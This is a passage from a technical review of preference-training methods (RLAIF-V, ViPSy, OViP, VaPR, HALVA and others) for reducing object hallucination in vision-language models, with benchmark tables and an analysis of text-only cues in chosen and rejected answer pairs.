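| LLaVA-1.5-7B, the policy | 3.72 | 4.0% | 9.6% | 43.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 | 21.6% | 18.5% | 41.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 | 30.6% | 24.3% | 41.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 | 29.6% | 25.6% | 42.07 |

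The average combines five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER, and the last column is the mean accuracy on three tests of visual understanding. Training on the policy's own answers lowered average hallucination by 21.5 points. Training on other models' answers lowered it by 9.2 to 14.0 points, or 43–65% as much. The policy therefore still learned from other models' answers, though much less, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the support argument.

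A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. When Nam and Jeong repeated the experiment five times with self-written answers, the Object HalBench rate had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Outside models did little harm when they wrote only the captions from which the method derives its object lists, with average hallucination between 4.26 and 5.12. The policy's own answers gave 7.14 even without an object list, which was lower than any other model's answers gave with one.

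But the ablation changes which model writes the answers, so it changes more than their probability. GPT-5 mini and the two larger Qwen models probably make fewer mistakes than LLaVA, and different ones. The worst of their eight descriptions might contain no visual error, or only an error that LLaVA would never make, in which case LLaVA would learn little about its own hallucinations. Training on another model's answers could also teach LLaVA to write longer descriptions, which would give it more chances to name an absent object. Nam and Jeong do not report coverage, which would help to check this.

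The medical experiment by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues suggests that an unfamiliar style need not be a serious obstacle, since training worked well when both answers imitated the reference style. But the rejected answers in those pairs always contained a medical error, while a strong model's worst description of an image may not contain any error. Some of the advantage of self-written answers in ViPSy may therefore come from rejected answers that contain the model's own mistakes. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern that training on errors GPT-4V inserts into correct answers does little to reduce the errors the trained model makes by itself.

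## Does sampling both answers from the model being trained remove the cues?

Sampling both answers from the policy removes the authorship cue, because the same model writes both under the same conditions. It does not remove cues that enter when a judge decides which answer is better. The procedure usually goes as follows:

1. The current model answers the same question about the same image several times, with random sampling.
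2. A judge scores the answers for statements that the image does not support.
3. The developer pairs a better answer with a worse one.
4. The model trains on the pairs, usually with DPO.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

RLAIF-V (2024) is an early example of sampling both answers from the model being trained. Yu and colleagues argued that two answers can differ in word choice and structure as well as content, and that these extra differences make learning harder. They therefore sampled both answers under the same conditions. They also repeated the sampling and training, because a fixed dataset stops matching the model's answers as the model changes.

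RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%. In a separate comparison, the rate was 10.1% with same-condition sampling and 25.7% without it. Same-condition sampling gives the two answers a shared style and makes both probable under the policy. The comparison can't show which of these effects helped.

### What same-condition sampling guarantees

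When both answers are sampled from the model being trained, any feature of the wording is as likely to appear in one as in the other before the judge chooses between them. A text-only cue can therefore only come from the judge's choice.

Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers have some yes-or-no feature, such as a closing sentence about the mood of the scene. Exactly one of two random answers has the feature with probability $2p(1-p)$. Let $w$ be the probability that the judge then prefers the answer that has it. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone will be right with probability

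$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + p(1-p)\,\lvert 2w-1 \rvert$$

If 30% of answers have the feature and the judge prefers it 70% of the time, the guess is right in 58% of pairs. Even if half the answers have it and the judge always prefers it, the guess is right in only 75% of pairs, because in half of the pairs both answers have the feature or neither does.

This limit disappears when the judge picks the best and the worst of many answers. With eight answers and $p$ = 0.5, at least one answer has the feature and at least one lacks it 99% of the time. A judge that ranked answers only by this feature could then produce a dataset in which the feature separates chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. Real judges use more than one feature, but a larger pool of answers can still strengthen a judge's bias as well as its useful signal. The limit also doesn't apply to length, since a judge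 that always picked the longer of two answers would make length a perfect cue.

### How a judge can bring cues back

A judge that counts wrong claims, as in RLAIF-V, can create a length cue even if it doesn't favor short answers. If every claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims and an answer with ten are equally reliable per claim, but when their error counts differ, the shorter answer has fewer errors 73% of the time. RLAIF-V's length filter corrects for this.

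Sampling both answers from the model being trained achieves little if the judge labels them poorly. In RLAIF-V, the judge turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and counts the claim as wrong if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The resulting pairs agreed with human judgments 96.7% of the time, and training on them gave a hallucination rate of 20.6%. When the judge scored whole answers instead, agreement fell to 66.7% and the hallucination rate was 53.1%, barely better than with no training.

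A judge does not need to be stronger than the policy if its task is simple enough. Yu and colleagues also had OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, check the claims in its own answers, and its response-level hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

Some judges score answers without the image. In *OViP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-only language model to score answers from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. They instructed the model not to rate an answer as very good if it was much more detailed than the reference. This instruction could directly create a cue against detail, whether or not the detail is true.

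*Optimizing LVLMs*, by a different group (Yu and colleagues), also took its original labels from a text-only model, DeepSeek-V3. The model received a list of the objects in each image and a reference answer. Its instructions encouraged detailed analysis as long as it contained no false claims, but DeepSeek-V3 could still mistake a true detail for a hallucination if neither the list nor the reference mentioned it.

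Coverage on AMBER moved in the opposite direction from what the instructions would suggest. It rose from 50.0% to 51.1% with OViP, whose judge marked down extra detail, and fell from 51.6% to 48.6% with the pipeline whose instructions encouraged detail. The instructions may still have had an effect, since the two methods differ in many other ways. But the results show that a developer has to measure a judge's bias in the finished pairs rather than infer it from the prompt.

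### Keeping errors out of the chosen answer

A judge that only ranks answers can choose one that contains errors. If one description has three invented objects and another has one, the judge picks the second, and DPO then makes everything in it more likely, including the invented object. Yu and colleagues designed their classifier pipeline to prevent this.

A classifier built from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, estimates the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. Its inputs are the image, the question, the correct answer and the model-generated answer. After training on 8,400 labelled answers, its labels matched DeepSeek-V3's on 90% of held-out examples. The policy answers each question five times. The chosen answer is the one with the lowest hallucination probability, and the rejected answer is the one with the highest. The pipeline drops the question unless the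 lowest probability is below 50% and the highest is at least 50%.

Yu and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of clean chosen answers, but the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier learned from a model that couldn't see the images, and its 90% agreement with that model doesn't measure how often it is right.

Still, the filter made a large difference. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after the second round of training. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so one percentage point is about one question.

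| Second-round training data | Object HalBench, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 48.7% | 50% |
| The policy's own answers, filtered | 13.7% | 34% |
| The same, with reference answers as the chosen ones | 24.3% | 48% |
| The policy's own answers, unfiltered | 19.0% | 65% |

Switching to reference answers, which also adds an authorship cue, gave worse results on both MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench. In the last row, without the filter, the training set was almost twice as large, yet the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher than before the round and higher than with reference answers. A model's own answers can therefore be worse training data than reference answers if too many of the chosen ones contain errors or too many of the rejected ones don't.

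The full method also gives more weight to pairs with a margin near zero. It reached 12.3% on Object HalBench and 30% on MMHal-Bench, and lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 34.7% to 13.6%. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 11.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V. However, its descriptions covered only 47.9% of the listed objects on AMBER, while GPT-4V's covered 67.1%.

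These results also come partly from a round of training before the on-policy one. In that first round, the chosen answers were the datasets' reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own hallucinated answers, which made authorship an obvious cue. Yu and colleagues added a loss term to help the model pick up the references' style and write longer answers.

The pipeline tends to drop the questions that the model finds hardest, because sampling from the policy often doesn't supply a correct answer to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, five attempts include a correct answer only 23% of the time, and sixteen attempts include one 56% of the time.

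### Checking single sentences with object detectors

Two samples can also be too similar for the model to learn anything from them. In SIMA, a fifth of the pairs contained identical answers. Long descriptions have the opposite problem, because two of them can differ in dozens of harmless ways but in only one or two facts.

SENTINEL (Peng et al., ICCV 2025) works with single sentences. According to Nam and Jeong, it uses object detectors to check which objects in the model's sentences are in the image, then trains the model to prefer a sentence that fits the context and has no hallucinated objects over one that has them. This is meant to stop a hallucination before the model builds the rest of its description on it. If both sentences continue the same text, that text cancels out of the DPO margin.

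An object detector doesn't assess writing style, so it won't reward a confident tone or a tidy structure. It can still favour sentences that name fewer objects, since these have fewer chances to fail. It is also little help in catching errors that don't involve the presence of an object, such as a wrong count or a wrong spatial relation.

In Nam and Jeong's tests, SENTINEL made LLaVA-1.5-7B name fewer absent objects but did not make it better at counting or at judging spatial relations and depth. The model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 5.3%, and its hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.8% to 13.6%. Its score on CV-Bench, which tests those other skills, stayed at 61.9%.

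### Building pairs during training

RLAIF-V samples a batch of answers, trains on it and then samples again. OViP builds pairs continuously, so each one comes from a very recent version of the model. At each step, the model writes 16 answers to a question. OViP keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores at least 6 out of 10, the rejected one scores at most 4, and the gap between them is more than twice the standard deviation of the 16 scores. This removes pairs that barely differ in quality.

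When no pair qualifies and the worst answer is poor enough, OViP uses the dataset's reference answer as the chosen one. This lets the model learn from hard questions, but it brings back the authorship cue and off-policy answers on those questions.

To test whether fresh answers help, Liu and colleagues compared training on continuously updated pairs with training on pairs sampled and filtered beforehand. They combined five benchmarks into an index on which the untrained model scores 0 and OViP scores 10 after two passes through the data. Continuous sampling scored at least 4 points higher, both with ordinary DPO and with OViP's own loss. The original model or an updated form of it wrote the answers in both versions, so authorship can't explain the gap. The gap probably arises because answers sampled at the start become less representative of the model's output as the model changes.

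Another of their experiments is less encouraging for the remedy. OViP's loss also includes image pairs, which keep the answer the same but replace the real image with a generated one, so the wording can't distinguish the two sides. When Liu and colleagues trained only on pairs of answers the model had written just before training, the model finished 2.3 points below its untrained state on a similar index. Training on both kinds of pair left it 4.3 points above. When they started from a model that had already gone through DPO, answer pairs alone did help, with a score of 4.6 against 7.9 for both kinds. A judge that can't see the image and marks down detail may partly explain why answer pairs alone did worse.

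### Can a model's own answers still come from language habits?

Nam and Jeong object that a model can write its own answers without relying much on the image. Language models learn which things usually go together, so a vision-language model may mention a fork whenever the image shows a plate. If all eight sampled answers mention a fork that isn't there, no pair can correct the error. If only some do, the judge will rightly reject those, but the model can learn to avoid the word "fork" without learning to check the image for one. Sampling both answers under the same conditions doesn't prevent this, because the cue comes from associations the model has already learned.

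Their method, ViPSy, gives the model extra visual information while it writes the answers:

1. The policy writes eight captions of an image.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, draws a new picture from each caption.
3. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists what they share. It then merges the eight lists into one, which serves as the visual cue.
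4. The policy describes the original image eight times, with the list in its prompt.
5. The judge picks the best-grounded and the worst-grounded description.
6. DPO trains the policy on this pair with the original image and question, but without the list.

(This "visual cue" is a list of objects and facts, unrelated to text-only cues.) The comparison is meant to filter out things the model merely imagined, since these may appear in a generated picture but not in the original. The judge's instructions also favor a worst answer that is plausible but unsupported over one that is only short or generic, which should weaken one possible length cue.

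The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average hallucination score of 25.24. Ordinary sampling and judging lowered it to 7.14 without the visual cue and 3.72 with it, so 84% of the total improvement came without the cue. The table compares the versions with and without the cue to other methods in Nam and Jeong's tests.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER hallucination rate | CV-Bench accuracy |
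|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 36.8% | 61.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6% | 15.8% | 42.4% |
| SENTINEL | 5.3% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| ViPSy without the visual cue | 7.6% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| ViPSy | 4.0% | 9.6% | 64.4% |

The visual cue halved the AMBER hallucination rate but made no difference on CV-Bench. This is weak support for the claim that the cue teaches the model to see better, rather than making it more careful about which objects it names. RLAIF-V's low CV-Bench score may partly reflect the test's answer format. When Liu and colleagues tested the released RLAIF-V model, it lost only 6.7 points in total across four general benchmarks, including CV-Bench.

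The generated pictures may also matter less than the list. When the judge compared the original image with a cropped copy instead of a generated picture, average hallucination was 4.76, which is about 70% of the drop from 7.14 to 3.72. In every version, a model about ten times the size of the policy writes the list. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model's visual ability, passed on through answers in the policy's own words.

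Two other judges, Qwen3-VL-30B and GPT-5 mini, agreed with the original judge's selections 98.4% and 95.8% of the time. This agreement makes random labelling errors unlikely, but all three judges could still share a preference.

### Smaller gains on newer models

Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four newer models, each of which wrote its own answers.

| Policy | Average hallucination, before and after | AMBER hallucination rate, before and after |
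|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.24 → 3.72 | 36.8% → 9.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 → 8.70 | 38.8% → 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 → 8.16 | 26.4% → 23.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 → 6.78 | 24.6% → 17.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 → 5.84 | 8.3% → 7.8% |

The average fell by 85% for LLaVA but by only 12–24% for the others. Newer models' lower initial hallucination rates can explain at most part of this difference, because Kimi-VL started with a higher AMBER rate than LLaVA and improved much less. Its remaining errors may be harder for the judge to find, or its eight answers may share the same errors more often.

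After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B also has a lower hallucination average than any of the newer models, although it is much weaker in general. A plausible reason is that it now writes shorter or more cautious descriptions, which would show up in a coverage score. Until someone reports that score, the results on newer models are probably the better guide to what the method can do today.

### Changing what the model sees

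Zhang and colleagues' P²-DPO also takes both answers from the policy but needs no judge. It labels each answer as chosen or rejected according to the image the model was given. In one type of pair, the model writes the chosen answer with the original image plus an enlarged crop of the region it attended to most, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased. In the other type, the rejected answer comes from an image with added noise, and the chosen answer comes from the clean image, with a decoding method that favours words whose probability drops when the noise is added.

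This ties the label to visual information more directly than a judge's opinion does, but it gives up the equal conditions that RLAIF-V required. The chosen answers come from a different prompt or decoding method than the rejected ones, and either difference could affect the wording in ways unrelated to the image.

A better view also doesn't always produce a better answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, check 5,733 pairs against human-written good and bad answers. It flagged 510 pairs, either because the chosen answer was close to the bad human answer or because it was worse than the rejected one. An automatic filter based on the answers' probabilities removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the remaining pairs were suspect. Two equally acceptable answers would pass this check, so it is a poor measure of how many pairs barely differ.

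The full P²-DPO method lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 36.4% to 26.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 29.0% to 24.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DPO on human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V gave 34.5% and 29.3%. P²-DPO also adds its own loss terms, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

### The cost of sampling and judging

For each pair, ViPSy needs 16 texts from the policy, eight generated images and ten calls to a 72-billion-parameter judge. Its training set of 7,000 pairs therefore takes at least 112,000 texts, 56,000 images and 70,000 judge calls. OViP took about 17 hours on seven GPUs. Four of them trained the model, and the other three ran the judge and the image generator. Apart from the weight updates and related processing, generating the 16 answers took the most time.

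Sampling more than two answers per image brings a fairly small improvement. With the visual cue in place, Nam and Jeong found an average AMBER hallucination rate of 13.2% when the judge had two answers to compare, 9.7% when it had eight and 9.4% when it had sixteen. A developer on a small budget could get most of the benefit from two answers per image and spend the rest of the budget on a more accurate judge. The RLAIF-V results suggest that a better judge would help, since training improved the model a lot when the judge checked claims one by one and hardly at all when it didn't.

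OViP and the classifier pipeline also rely on reference answers, which someone has to write for every question. RLAIF-V and ViPSy avoid this by judging answers against the image.

Developers also can't fully share the work of sampling pairs, because each set is on-policy only for the model that generated it. In ViPSy's ablation, answers from other models gave only about half the improvement.

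## Does inserting small errors into a correct answer remove the cues?

Inserting small errors removes most differences in length and style, but the inserted words can become a cue. An editor, usually a language model, changes a few words in a dataset's correct answer to make it wrong, and the altered copy becomes the rejected answer. In an ideal minimal-edit pair, the answers differ only in those words, and only the image shows which answer is right.

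### From loose insertion to phrase replacement

POVID is an early example with little control over the edit. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V for a "highly confusing" caption that was "generally similar" to the correct one. The prompt set no limit on length or style. The description that GPT-4V added helps explain why a text-only model can pick the chosen answer in 99.5% of pairs.

Training on these errors still reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 39.6%. But the model's score on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, rose only from 85.9 to 86.0. The model would show this pattern if it had learned to leave out extra description, though Zhou and colleagues report no coverage score that could confirm this.

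Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, controlled the edit more tightly when they trained their HALVA models. They used Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, to write correct descriptions from images and human annotations. They then instructed a language model to replace individual phrases while keeping the style and making the result sensible. For example, a skateboarder in a white shirt became a rollerblader in a black dress. Some replacements came from lists of objects that often appear together, and the language model generated the others freely.

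The errors are small but numerous. The 21,500 training examples contain 8.1 replacements on average, and detailed descriptions contain 11.3 in about 71 words.

HALVA also uses a loss that compares only the replaced phrases:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_i)}{\pi_\theta(c_i)+\pi_\theta(h_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is a correct phrase, $h_i$ its replacement and $N$ the number of replacements. Each probability depends on the image, the question and the preceding words. A second term keeps the policy close to the reference model. The comparison excludes shared words, so the model can't lower this loss by changing their probabilities.

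On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 32.2%, while coverage rose from 51.0% to 53.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model's rate hardly changed, from 30.5% to 30.4%. The smaller model's score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose much more, from 74.7 to 83.4. That gain depended on 1,500 added pairs in which the rejected answer reversed a "yes" or "no". Without them, the score was 74.1. LLaVA answers "yes" too often, so these pairs may have corrected that bias more than they improved its vision.

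### How VaPR makes its pairs

Wadhawan and colleagues built VaPR's 30,000 pairs from LLaVA-665K, a public set of training examples for vision-language models, in three stages:

1. They removed examples that were unsuitable for editing, including text-only tasks, multiple-choice questions and questions about writing in the image. About 270,000 examples remained.
2. They used keywords to sort the questions into ten types, such as colour, counting, spatial relations and captioning. A question with keywords from several types went into a mixed category.
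3. GPT-4o edited a selection of answers from each type, with a different prompt for each type.

The editor works from the question and the answer, without the image. Wadhawan and colleagues chose this design because language models handle text more reliably than vision-language models handle images. General prompts had often led to irrelevant changes or extra words, so the team used task-specific prompts that specify what to change. The editor must write a new answer that is realistic and "linguistically very similar" to the original. The prompts don't specify a length, but a close copy will usually be about as long as the original.

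For yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o reverses the answer and writes both versions as full sentences. The dataset contains equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. For captions, GPT-4o lists details such as colours and positions, then changes a random 50–75% of them, so a VaPR caption can contain many errors.

An editor may keep reusing the same few substitutions. For colours and counts, Wadhawan and colleagues therefore keep a penalty list of the most common replacements, which GPT-4o must not use, and update it after every ten edits. If GPT-4o uses a banned word, it gets one more attempt, and if that fails, the example goes back into the pool. For captions, a similar list also discourages GPT-4o from always changing the same kind of detail.

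Three annotators, including some of the paper's authors, judged each of 500 pairs, and 97% of the pairs met the criteria for a good rejected answer. The annotators had to ignore length and similarity of wording, so the check suggests that the inserted errors are real but doesn't test for text-only cues.

### Results on ten benchmarks

DPO on VaPR raised scores by an average of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These percentages are relative to each model's starting scores, and the gains in points are smaller (see the averages below). The last column gives results on NaturalBench, the benchmark of paired images.

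| Model | Average before training | After supervised training | After DPO | NaturalBench, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 42.7 | 46.0 | 12.7 → 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 14.9 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 24.3 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 30.8 → 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.4 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

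Three quarters of LLaVA-1.5-7B's total gain in points comes from three benchmarks on which GPT-4 grades free-form answers. Style can influence those grades, so NaturalBench is better evidence of visual learning. All six models improved on it, though most gained less than two points.

Results on individual visual skills are mixed. On CV-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.2% for counting but fell from 56.3% to 54.3% for judging distance. On NaturalBench, the trained models went from overusing "yes" to answering "no" more often than "yes". Always answering "no" can't be right for both images, so the shift toward "no" alone doesn't explain the gains. But reducing the bias toward "yes" may have let the models use visual information they already had.

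Supervised training on the same data lowered all 60 scores across six models and ten benchmarks. Wadhawan and colleagues conclude that DPO's gains come from the contrast between the answers rather than the choice of examples. This is convincing, but the contrast includes any remaining cue as well as the visual error.

The large losses for the Qwen models also suggest an advantage of minimal edits. Supervised training makes a model imitate the dataset's answers, which may be worse than its own. When DPO uses minimally edited pairs, both answers have nearly the same style, so training puts little pressure on the model to imitate it. Off-policy answers may therefore do less damage when the two answers in a pair share most of their words.

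### A fairer comparison with POVID and SIMA

VaPR's main comparison with earlier methods uses models that other groups released, which differ in training data and settings. The runs behind the reward-accuracy curves are a fairer comparison because Wadhawan and colleagues used the same base model and settings for each dataset. They repeated these runs with three more base models. The table gives averages over the ten benchmarks.

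| Base model | Untrained | SIMA, 10,000 pairs | POVID, 17,000 pairs | VaPR, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.7 |

VaPR did best for every model, even though POVID's dataset is larger. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing text-only cues, because POVID has different questions and a different editor, and a fifth of SIMA's pairs contain identical answers. A better test would keep VaPR's questions and chosen answers and compare loosely inserted errors with minimal edits. Wadhawan and colleagues don't report such a test.

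Wadhawan and colleagues also tried the open model Qwen3-32B as an editor, and report that the resulting models reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's edits. This figure overstates how close the two editors' results are, because LLaVA-1.5-7B already reaches 96% without this training. Qwen3's edits gave this model about 70% of the gain that GPT-4o's edits did, from a slightly smaller dataset. Qwen3 also sometimes changed one detail without changing others that depended on it, mainly in captions and reasoning answers, which Wadhawan and colleagues left out. Such an answer can contradict itself, which a reader can notice without the image.

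### Cues that a small edit can leave

The rejected answer is longer in 79% of VaPR's pairs, but by only one token on average. When the chosen answer is longer, the average difference is ten tokens. When the lengths differ clearly, the chosen answer therefore tends to be the longer one, and a classifier could learn this.

The substitutions can also give the answer away. Let $P(a)$ be the share of correct answers to some type of question that contain word $a$, and let $Q(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the editor replaces $a$ with $b$. For a pair that differs only in these two words, the probability that $a$ is the original is

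$$\Pr(a \text{ is original}) = \frac{P(a)\,Q(b \mid a)}{P(a)\,Q(b \mid a) + P(b)\,Q(a \mid b)}$$

The text gives no cue to the correct answer only if the editor replaces $a$ with $b$ as many times as it replaces $b$ with $a$ across the dataset. Suppose 20% of couches are black and 1% are orange, and the editor replaces each colour with the other 10% of the time. Choosing "black" over "orange" is then right in 95% of these pairs, so even this one-word edit leaves a strong text-only cue.

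VaPR's yes-or-no pairs satisfy this condition for the words "yes" and "no", because GPT-4o always swaps them and the correct answers are balanced. Colour swaps are not balanced in this way. The penalty list stops GPT-4o from overusing one replacement, but may also push it towards colours that are rare in real photographs. In one published example, black couches become orange, and in another, a white living room becomes turquoise. A developer could reduce this cue by including, for every substitution, an equal number of pairs in each direction.

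An altered detail can be more plausible than the original. In one VaPR pair, the correct answer places a toilet in the woods, and the edited one places it in a bathroom. Someone guessing by plausibility would choose the wrong answer. The overall accuracy of such guessing depends on how often these cases occur, which a few examples can't show.

Several weak cues can add up to a stronger one. If the wording around each altered detail were enough to pick out the original 60% of the time, and these cues were independent, a majority vote over eleven details would be right about 75% of the time. Long captions with many edits may therefore be easier to tell from the originals by text alone than short answers with one edit.

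Wadhawan and colleagues report no text-only classifier for VaPR, and Li and colleagues' tests of public datasets don't include it. The closest evidence is from Khanbayov and Kurban, whose judges scored at chance on similar edits, but those judges weren't trained and so couldn't learn an editor's habits. Until someone trains a text-only classifier on VaPR, the gradual rise in VaPR's reward accuracy is only indirect evidence that the dataset's cues are weak.

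### Are inserted errors the right errors?

Yang and colleagues object to inserted errors because the model in training may rarely make them. In a hypothetical example of when this matters, an image contains four planes, but the model usually says "three". The table shows two ways to widen the log-probability gap between "four" and an inserted "six" by 2 nats, and one way to widen the gap between "four" and "three" by the same amount.

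| Rejected word | What training changes | "Four" | "Three" | "Six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | Nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| "Six", inserted | Raises the score of "four" by 1, lowers "six" by 1 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| "Six", inserted | Lowers the score of "six" by 2 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| "Three", the model's own error | Lowers the score of "three" by 2 | 62% | 17% | 21% |

An inserted error helps if training makes the correct word more likely. But if training mainly makes the inserted word less likely, some of that word's probability moves to the model's usual error. Using the model's own error as the rejected word avoids this problem.

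*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) provides some support for the objection. In its captioning experiments, training against hallucinations that the model generated itself worked better than training against errors written by a GPT-4 model using HALVA's strategy. The training method was contrastive alignment, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

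Sarkar and colleagues made a closer comparison by using HA-DPO's method to train on HALVA's pairs. The rejected answers in HA-DPO's original pairs come from the model's own descriptions. After training on HALVA's pairs, 14.6% of the object mentions in captions were hallucinated, compared with 11.0% for HA-DPO's pairs. But the model trained on HALVA's pairs scored higher on questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, with 631.7 out of 800 against 618.3.

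POVID offers evidence in the other direction. Besides GPT-4V's errors, Zhou and colleagues used errors that the model itself made when they added noise to the image. They generated each rejected token from the correct preceding words, so the two answers had the same length. After training with these errors alone, 50.4% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 39.6% for GPT-4V's errors alone and 31.8% for both together. GPT-4V's longer rejected answers may have made the captions plainer, so the difference between the first two results doesn't show that GPT-4V's errors taught the model more about images.

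### Do near-identical answers cancel the visual signal?

Zhang and colleagues object to pairs that differ only in their text, whether someone corrected an error or inserted one. In their account of P²-DPO, they divide the model's parameters into vision-related and language-related groups. For the vision-related group, $\theta_1$, the DPO gradient depends on the difference

$$\Delta(\theta_1) = \nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m) - \nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)$$

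P²-DPO argues that an answer's gradient tends to be larger when the answer depends more on visual information. It also argues that if both answers in a pair depend on this information to a similar degree, the two gradients cancel and the vision-related parameters change little. Its image-based pairs are meant to avoid this.

This argument has a gap because two gradients can have the same size but point in different directions. "Four planes" and "six planes" depend equally on the image, but one gradient strengthens the evidence for four and the other for six. Their difference therefore need not be close to zero.

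At the first differing word, the calculation is exact. Both words follow the same text, so the softmax denominator is the same for each and drops out:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{four}) - \log\pi_\theta(\text{six}) = z_{\text{four}} - z_{\text{six}}$$

Here $z$ is a word's score before softmax. The gradient for the vision-related parameters is zero at this point only if small changes to those parameters move both scores equally. If the image helps the model tell four planes from six, the gradient will generally be nonzero. The words before the difference cancel, but they contain no information about which answer is correct, so losing them does no harm.

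Zhang and colleagues' second proposition, which they label heuristic, also gives some support to minimal edits. They propose that the training signal for vision-related parameters tends to grow with the difference between the visual features that the two answers imply. By that standard, a one-word factual edit, such as changing "four" to "six", can be more useful than a complete change of style, because only the factual edit implies a different picture.

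The weaker objection that minimal edits may slow learning is still reasonable, because the answers differ in fewer places and the total gradient may therefore be smaller. But VaPR's gains on NaturalBench show that DPO can learn from such pairs.

HALVA's results suggest that the loss affects how well inserting small errors works. When Sarkar and colleagues trained on their pairs, the share of hallucinated object mentions fell from 15.4% to 14.6% with HA-DPO's whole-answer loss and to 11.7% with their own phrase-level loss. Incomplete cancellation of the shared words' gradients is a more plausible explanation than full cancellation, which would leave only the replaced phrases that HALVA's loss also compares. Each answer has about eight replacements, so many shared words come after a difference, and their gradients can add noise to the whole-answer loss. HALVA's loss also controls the distance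 from the reference model differently, so the shared words may not explain the whole gap.

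## Does correcting the model's own answers work better?

Correcting the model's own answers combines the two previous remedies. The model answers a question about an image, and an expert changes only the mistakes. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. The rejected answer therefore contains an error that the model really makes, and the two answers share much of their wording. Some models trained this way hallucinate very little, but they also tend to describe less. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the pairs, because the best-known method also adds supervised training. And if the corrected answer is always the chosen one, any trace of the expert's wording becomes a text-only cue.

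### Human corrections in RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues used corrections for RLHF-V because people find long answers hard to rank. Annotators often disagreed about which description was better when the two had different flaws, and a ranking didn't include the correct answer, such as the time on a clock. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, 20% about positions and 17% about numbers.

With 200 corrected pairs, the hallucination rate was about as low as with ten times as many ranked pairs from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF. But a different model wrote the ranked answers, so this doesn't show that correcting answers works better than ranking the same answers.

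On a human-labelled test of 146 questions, the share of Muffin's answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that drop came from ordinary supervised training on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with human answers, which lowered the rate to 65.1%. Adding plain DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it further to 57.5%, and using a version of DPO that gives the corrected segments more weight instead lowered it to 55.5%. The pairs therefore account for a drop of 8 to 10 points, or 11 to 14 answers.

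The same corrections helped less when the model hadn't written the original answers. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on them, its hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms, compared with about 26% for Muffin, which had written the originals. This may be because a model learns most from its own mistakes, but LLaVA was also weaker to begin with. Careful human editing also left cues in the text that let a text-only model pick the corrected answer in 85.5% of RLHF-V's pairs.

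### HA-DPO and a shared style

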